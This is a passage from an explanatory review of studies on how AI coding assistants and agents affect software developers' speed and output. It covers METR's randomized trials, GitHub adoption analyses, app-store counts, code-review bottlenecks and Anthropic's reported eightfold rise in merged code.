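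Other experiments with set tasks showed smaller effects. In a company trial by Paradis and colleagues, developers finished 21% faster, according to Becker and colleagues. Vaithilingam and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in completion time in an earlier experiment.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials in which developers did their normal jobs. Three companies gave Copilot to a random part of their staff first and to the rest later. Since the developers were all doing different work, the researchers counted the pull requests each one completed per week:

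| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +18% | 19 |
| An electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54% | 43 |
| Combined | | | +26% | 10 |

Only the Microsoft result is statistically significant by itself. Only 8.5% of the invited developers there signed up in the first two weeks, and 42.5% had done so after two reminders in February 2023. Comparing all invited developers with uninvited ones would therefore understate Copilot's effect on those who used it, so Cui and colleagues in effect divide the difference in output by the difference in take-up. For example, if invited developers completed 4% more pull requests and their rate of Copilot use was 40 percentage points higher, the estimated gain would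 be 10% for those who used Copilot because they were invited. Such a small difference between groups is hard to measure, so the standard errors are large even with thousands of developers.

Accenture had run another trial but laid off 42% of the participants partway through. Output in the Copilot group appeared to fall by 39%, with a standard error almost as large. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

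If working hours and pull request size stayed the same, 26% more pull requests a week would mean about 21% less time for each. Cui and colleagues think the size is fairly stable within a company, but Becker and colleagues object that developers with AI may split the same work into more pull requests. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a slightly larger share of pull requests than before, so the extra ones were not obviously worse. At Accenture, however, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

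All these results concern autocomplete from 2022 and 2023. They show that even a weak tool could save a lot of time on a suitable task, but we can't infer from them how much time an agent saves in 2026.

### METR's trial of February to June 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR fixed the list of tasks before deciding which ones could be done with AI. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues that needed work, with larger ones broken into tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task.

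The developers completed 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI on 136 of them. On those, they could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, which by then included an agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use any AI, including autocomplete. They earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and reported how long they had worked on each task, including changes that reviewers asked for.

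Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate comes from a regression that corrects for this.

Hardly anyone had expected a slowdown:

| Who estimated | When | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | Forecast | −39% |
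| 54 machine learning experts | Forecast | −38% |
| The developers | Before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers | After the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | | +19% |

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but weeks of using the tools barely changed their opinion of how much time AI saved. People can also underestimate the benefit. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, Copilot users thought it had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average estimate. This suggests that such estimates reflect what people expect of a tool at least as much as what happened when they used it.

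### Explanations for the slowdown

For the 74 tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues labelled the developers' activity about every ten seconds. When AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the model's output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

The researchers examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. Because the study had so few tasks, they warn against relying heavily on any one of these judgments.

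Three of the five likely causes of the slowdown concern the projects. The developers knew the code so well that a model had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar. The repositories were large and complicated. Much of what a developer needed to know was also undocumented, such as which odd-looking line had to stay to handle older data.

Another likely cause is that the models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the ones they kept. One reported having "wasted at least an hour" on an attempt with AI before starting again without it.

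The fifth cause is optimism, which is needed to explain why there was a slowdown at all. Developers were free to ignore AI, so if they had been able to tell when it was slowing them down, they would have stopped using it, and the average effect could hardly have been worse than zero. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, or accepted being slower because the work was easier, but the evidence on this is unclear.

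Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, although only 44% of the developers had tried Cursor before. Those who had were slowed about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Much longer practice could still help. The unfamiliar editor didn't seem to be the cause either, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still slower with it. Developers rarely used AI on tasks where it was off limits, with three cases in 54 recordings.

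Another objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the developers did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work on the AI-allowed tasks. The additional code could include useful tests and extra features, as well as wordier code for the same job. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

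Becker and colleagues found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experts working on mature projects with high standards. They don't claim that AI slows down most developers.

### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned readers not to trust them. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new recruits worked on more varied projects, including some smaller and newer ones.

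| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks that AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than the figures suggest, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users were less likely to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

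A small calculation shows how much one such task can matter. Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks, which take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one task like the one just described:

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary tasks | 18 | 17.1 | −5% |
| One task that suits AI | 20 | 2 | −90% |
| All ten | 38 | 19.1 | −50% |

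If a developer with ten tasks submits only the nine ordinary ones, the trial will estimate the effect on completion time at about −5%. Recruiting a thousand developers like her would make that estimate more precise but no closer to −50%, the effect on total time across all ten tasks. METR's regression uses the logarithm of time, which gives short and long tasks equal weight. By that method, the effect on all ten tasks would be −24%, so leaving out the tenth would still hide most of the effect.

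The real bias may be smaller. METR doesn't know how many tasks developers withheld, and it believes that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. Withholding a task also shows only that the developer expected AI to help, and such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time developers spent on tasks by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Their predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, but far less than they believed. TFD reached a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled the most favourable ones in it. That is a deliberately generous guess, and the data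 cannot confirm it because developers never submitted the missing tasks.

METR also contributed to the problem by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less compensation for giving up AI. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without it, and one finished none of them. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

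Randomly assigning whole developers, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI would stop developers from choosing tasks based on the fear of having to do them without AI. But half of the participants would then have to work without AI for the entire trial, and even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to that.

### Why developers report much larger gains

Self-reported speedups in 2026 are far above any that METR has measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work was with AI, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

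Exaggeration probably explains part of this. METR examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The respondents were also a selected group, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

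Even an honest and accurate answer can be misleading, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. She completes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. AI then cuts a pull request to one hour and leaves documents as they were, so she now completes four of each. There are three ways to express her gain:

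- Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so she does it 1.67 times as fast.
- Her new day's work would have taken 24 hours by hand, so she does it 3 times as fast.
- If the value of her work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen by a factor of 2.24.

A developer gets the largest of the three estimates by asking how long everything she made last month would have taken by hand. This can overstate the time saved because it counts work she would never have done without AI, such as a day's pull requests that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates of how long AI-assisted work would have taken unaided, and treats them as an upper limit on the time saved.

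METR intended its trials to measure something closer to the first quantity, since the developers chose work that their projects needed. But as agents came into use, some developers said they were attempting different kinds of tasks, so the tasks in the second trial may fall between the old mix and the new one.

### What accounts for the differing results

The weakest tool, the Copilot of 2022, produced the largest speedup, cutting the time to write a toy web server by more than half. Much stronger models slowed experts down in 2025, so better tools can't be the main reason the trials disagree. The trials differed most in the work developers did. A freelancer who starts a small, standard program from scratch has a lot to type and look up, while a maintainer who has known a project for five years may need only a few lines and knows where they go.

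Familiarity doesn't explain everything either. The new recruits in METR's second trial worked on a wider range of projects, including small and young ones, where AI should help more. But their measured speedup was smaller than the returning developers'. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance. Selection effects may also have been stronger among the new recruits.

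Small experiments published in 2026 are just as mixed. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gave participants 25 minutes for a programming task that involved a database. The 62 people with AI completed more of every part than the 14 without it, who also reported more effort and frustration. By contrast, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that on the first day of tests at a robotics company, developers finished 3 of 12 tasks in time with an agent and 9 of 12 without one. On one task with a 60-minute limit, the two developers without the agent needed 38 and 42 minutes, and both developers with it ran out of time. With two people per task in each condition, one skilled developer could easily change the result, but the test shows that slowdowns still occurred with tools newer than those of early 2025.

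Newer models seem to save more time than older ones. METR's returning developers went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. Only 10 of the original 16 came back, but selection should have made their speedup look smaller. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) provides more direct evidence. Participants each had eight hours of working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

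This design avoids the refusals and withheld tasks of the earlier trial, because nobody has to work without AI and nobody chooses the task. But it can only compare one model with another. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down on this task, Fable 5 might only have offset that slowdown, though this seems unlikely for this kind of work. The design also relies on a single task that suits trying many variations and measuring each, which is a narrow basis for judging a developer's ordinary week.

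The pilot counts hours of active human work, which also solves the problem of timing a task when the developer does other work while an agent runs. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes describing a task to an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then reviews the result for 10 minutes. The task would have taken her an hour by hand. With the agent, it took 17% longer from start to finish but 67% less of her working time. Some developers in METR's second trial worked this way and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who run several agents at once, and those people may well gain the most.

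Finishing one task faster can mean spending more time on the next. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an online experiment, people with a coding agent did better on an initial programming task than people without one but understood the resulting code less well. When they extended that code, the agent gave them no advantage in accuracy, although they preferred working with it. METR's trials count time spent on changes requested in review, but not time a developer may spend months later on code she never fully understood.

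## Whether more code becomes more software

A developer who finishes tasks sooner can write more code in a week, but users gain nothing from that code until somebody reviews, merges and releases it and they install the release. Researchers' counts of activity at each of these steps have grown at very different rates since AI tools arrived.

### What the counts measure

For example, adding an option to choose the separator when exporting a table might take twelve changed lines, two commits and one pull request. The option would then ship in the next release, which some number of people would download.

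None of these counts measures value. The number of lines goes up when an agent writes the same logic twice, and the number of pull requests goes up when a developer splits one change into three. A project with monthly releases will still have twelve a year, even if each contains twice as many improvements. Downloads are a closer measure of value, but a program that five accountants depend on may be worth more than a game that thousands of people open once. When METR asked technical workers about the value of their work in 2026, it settled for a loose definition, what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", which repositories don't record.

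The later counts are still more informative than the earlier ones, because more people have to find the work worthwhile before they rise.

### Matching developers who adopt AI with developers who don't

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential Copilot data, covering more than 100,000 developers. They dated each developer's adoption of a tool from subscription and usage records or from traces in public repositories. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file called `CLAUDE.md`, so a developer's first commit to such a file shows roughly when she started using Claude Code.

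Developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, so their output might have risen anyway. To allow for this, the researchers matched each adopter with someone who opened a pull request exactly a year before the adopter first used the tool, and who had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks. If a developer first used Claude Code on 10 June 2025, her match opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. A match from the same year might have been using AI privately, as many people who leave no public trace of it do, and active developers who really avoid AI may be unusual in other ways.

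The researchers then compared each person's weekly output with her own earlier average. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9, a rise of 125%, and her match goes from 4 to 4.6, a rise of 15%, the estimated effect is 110%. The published figures average these percentages over developers, so someone who makes one commit a month counts as much as someone who makes five a day. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% in the most active quarter, who write most of the code. Total output therefore rose by less than the published averages.

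Developers were not assigned the tools at random, so Demirer and colleagues checked whether their method exaggerates effects by applying it to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, had a brief increase in activity that then disappeared. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, kept a gain of 23%. Some of that gain may come from Docker itself, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that enthusiasm alone could explain. After developers adopted interactive agents, commits rose by 109%, and the effect lasted the full 30 weeks of the study.

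Two other checks also supported the result. Adopters and their matches had followed parallel trends before the adoption date. And among the first Claude Code users, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while Copilot's first users, whose model stayed the same throughout 2022, showed no such rise. This timing makes it unlikely that a burst of enthusiasm explains the effect.

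The outcome data come only from public repositories, and companies' private projects could follow a different pattern. The researchers compared public traces with GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that the traces captured only 24% of the people using autonomous agents, but 73% of those people's activity with the agents.

### Smaller gains at each step

These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, in per cent:

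| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Repositories worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 30 |

Demirer and colleagues add up the gains from each generation of tools and estimate that commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents are added and 180% with all three generations. The corresponding total for releases is only about 30%. They didn't observe these totals in any single developer, since the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025.

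Wordy code may explain some of the gap at the top of the table, because it inflates the line count, but it can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. The developers also don't seem to have split the same work into smaller commits, because the average number of lines per commit didn't fall.

The releases row is the least certain. Autonomous agents can't publish releases, so their cell is empty. But some people in the interactive group also used autonomous agents, which probably made possible some of the releases in that group's 20% increase. The estimate also covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, so it leaves out anyone who published their first release with AI's help. For Claude Code, it covers 2,800 people, compared with more than 17,000 in the estimate for commits. The increase also varied by tool, from 29% among Claude Code's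 users to about 1% or less among users of Codex and of Copilot's interactive agent.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four online stores and measured how much each month's new programs were used in their first three months. They left out apps from companies such as Apple and Google, whose apps often come preinstalled.

| Store | New programs a month, earlier | New programs a month, 2026 | Total early use of new programs |
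|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Flat |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before |

On Google Play, the change is a recovery, because the number of new apps had been falling since 2020. The fourth site, SourceForge, which hosts older kinds of desktop software, showed no acceleration.

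When the number of programs grows but total use stays the same, the average new program has fewer users. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers conclude that most of the additional apps don't reach people, and they rule out that users are finding programs that suit them better.

That second conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that find some audience would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Users could then be spreading the same time over a better choice of apps. The data do make it very unlikely that a wave of popular new software had appeared by early 2026.

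The cause is also unclear. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for apps than before. App store ratings and downloads don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

### A model of the bottleneck

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each step combines what arrives from the step before with human work. For a single step, it is

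$$Y = \left(a X^{\rho} + (1-a) H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

X is the incoming work, such as finished code, H is the human effort spent on it, such as review, and Y is the result. The weight a sets how much X matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is very large, plentiful code can make up for scarce review. If σ is close to zero, extra code is almost useless without more review, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels.

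The researchers' estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, the formula becomes

$$Y = \left(0.5\,X^{-3} + 0.5\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

When X = H = 1, Y = 1. If AI triples X and human effort stays the same, the bracket is 0.5/27 + 0.5 ≈ 0.519 and Y is 1.24, so three times as much code raises the result by 24%. As X grows without limit, its term approaches zero and Y approaches $0.5^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$, so more code alone can't raise the result by more than 26%. A small increase in human effort has a much larger effect: if X is 3 and H rises from 1 to 1.2, Y is 1.48.

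The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same equal weights, it is 26% at σ = 0.25, 100% at σ = 0.5 and 700% at σ = 0.75. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher.

Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines and any gain further along must have passed through the steps in between. They looked for the two values, one for σ and one for the influence of the incoming work, that best reproduce the decline. That influence came out at 0.75, not the 0.5 of the example. Feeding the 228% increase in lines through their formula gives these predictions:

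| Measure | Predicted gain (%) | Measured gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54 | 51 |
| Commits | 30 | 36 |
| Pull requests | 19 | 11 |
| Repositories worked on | 13 | 14 |
| Releases | 9 | 10 |

The model fits well, but a fit with two adjustable numbers and five data points can't establish that software production works this way. The researchers call the model highly stylised and the result suggestive.

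The same formula underestimates the gains from agents. If interactive agents helped only with writing lines of code, the 741% increase in lines would lead to about 9% more releases. Releases actually rose by 20%, and files, commits and pull requests also rose much more than predicted. Agents apparently help with some of the later steps too, for example by summarising a change for the person who has to approve it.

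### Review inside companies

GitHub's public projects include a lot of hobby work, so evidence from companies is also useful. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies using data up to March 2026 from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover 700,000 workers and include code, calendars and the lists teams use to assign tasks and mark them as done.

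The companies adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some. Chen and Stratton compared early adopters with companies that adopted later or not at all. For example, if pull requests rise from 100 to 130 a week at a company that has just adopted agents, and from 100 to 107 at one that hasn't yet, the estimated effect is 23 percentage points. The method assumes that without AI, pull requests would have changed by the same percentage at both companies.

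Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, probably in part because they are averages over everyone at a company, including people who rarely use the tools.

Chen and Stratton then counted the tasks and larger projects that teams completed. They found a small increase that could be due to chance, and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Low use of the tools can't explain the gap between code and completed work, since both figures come from the same companies. The tasks also don't seem to have grown. Chen and Stratton used a model trained to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average prediction didn't change.

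These results could still fit an increase of, say, 8% in completed work, which most companies would be glad to have. The study shows that much of the extra code didn't turn into finished tasks, but it doesn't rule out that agents helped.

Code review appears to be the obstacle in these records. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Even a modest increase in work can cause much longer delays in a queue. Suppose a team can review ten pull requests a day and receives eight, at random times. In the simplest queueing model, a pull request spends an average of 1/(10 − 8) days in review, or half a day. If 20% more arrive, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.6), or two and a half days. If each review also takes a little longer, so that the team can complete only nine a day, the backlog keeps growing.

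Chen and Stratton detected no effect on employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a company's total staff. The estimate for engineers is much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

A company that has reorganised its work around agents may achieve much larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic sells Claude and so benefits from such figures, but it calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

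In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much useful output this implies. In his simplest model, coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. If code output rises by a factor M, total output rises by a factor $M^{\beta}$. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is √8, or about 2.8.

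That model assumes σ = 1. Kwa then varied σ, here the elasticity between coding and all other work, and the answer hardly moved:

| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If σ is low, extra code is worth little, so researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free many hours for other work. If σ is high, coding needn't have sped up as much, because researchers would choose to spend more time on it. Kwa finds the first row implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. He estimates the gain at about 2.5 times, after accounting for the fact that AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most.

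Kwa's elasticity covers a researcher's whole job, while the 0.25 of Demirer and colleagues covers each step from lines of code to releases, so the two figures don't necessarily contradict each other. Demirer and colleagues also hold human effort at each step fixed, whereas Kwa lets people move the hours they save to other work.

Moving hours from coding to review makes a large difference even when the two are strong complements. In the earlier example with equal weights and σ = 0.25, suppose one person divides her day equally between coding and review, and AI makes her coding three times as fast. Output rises by 24% if she keeps the same hours, and by 55% if she cuts her coding time by 39% and spends the saved hours on review. If coding were instant, output would rise by 26% with her review hours unchanged and by 152% if she reviewed all day. Part of the bottleneck might therefore disappear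 as teams reorganise, provided that the people who used to write code can do the work that is now scarce.

Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of new code is worth about as much as a line of old code. He says this could be wrong if agents use more lines for the same job, or if researchers produce a lot of barely useful code or write more than is sensible because it is fun. In METR's 2025 trial of AI's effect on task times, the ten developers whose data allow a comparison wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a factor of 1.8 lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2.

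His colleague Nate Rush also thinks a twofold gain is plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, he argues, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. In Kwa's simplest model, that would mean a gain of about 1.6-fold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a similar private estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the gain for AI research in general at 1.7-fold. These numbers are judgments, and Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its staff divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

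A large gain for each researcher may not speed up a company's progress by as much. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that the speedup in its progress from AI was "well short of" a doubling. Kwa considers this compatible with his estimate, because AI research also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply.

### How long the bottleneck might last

Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, as it has for the companies in Chen and Stratton's data. The company now has Claude read every proposed change before it is merged. In a test on past changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the review does catch some problems that people don't. However, the figure doesn't account for false warnings, which take up people's time. A tool that finds bugs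 can also only partly replace a maintainer, who has to decide whether a change belongs in the project.

Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the later steps, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Their results offer some support, since autocomplete helped only with typing, while autonomous agents now deliver whole pull requests. But reviewing, testing with users and finding an audience are different kinds of work, and progress on one step doesn't guarantee progress on the next.

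Some gains don't appear in counts of apps or releases. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so the work would probably not have happened without AI. Fixes like these benefit customers but add no apps to any store, and a single release could contain all of them.

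Other gains may just be delayed. In the GitHub data, the effect on releases built up gradually, as one would expect when a release follows months of coding. Earlier technologies also took time to raise productivity. Using data from 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI lost productivity at first and gained later. That was a different technology, used in factories, so the finding is evidence that such delays happen but not that one is happening in software. In a survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between AI's apparent benefits and measured productivity, which they think probably reflects delayed revenue.

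The delay also affects the evidence, because both large studies cover coding only up to March 2026, when many developers had used agents for less than a year. GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, it was receiving 275 million a week.
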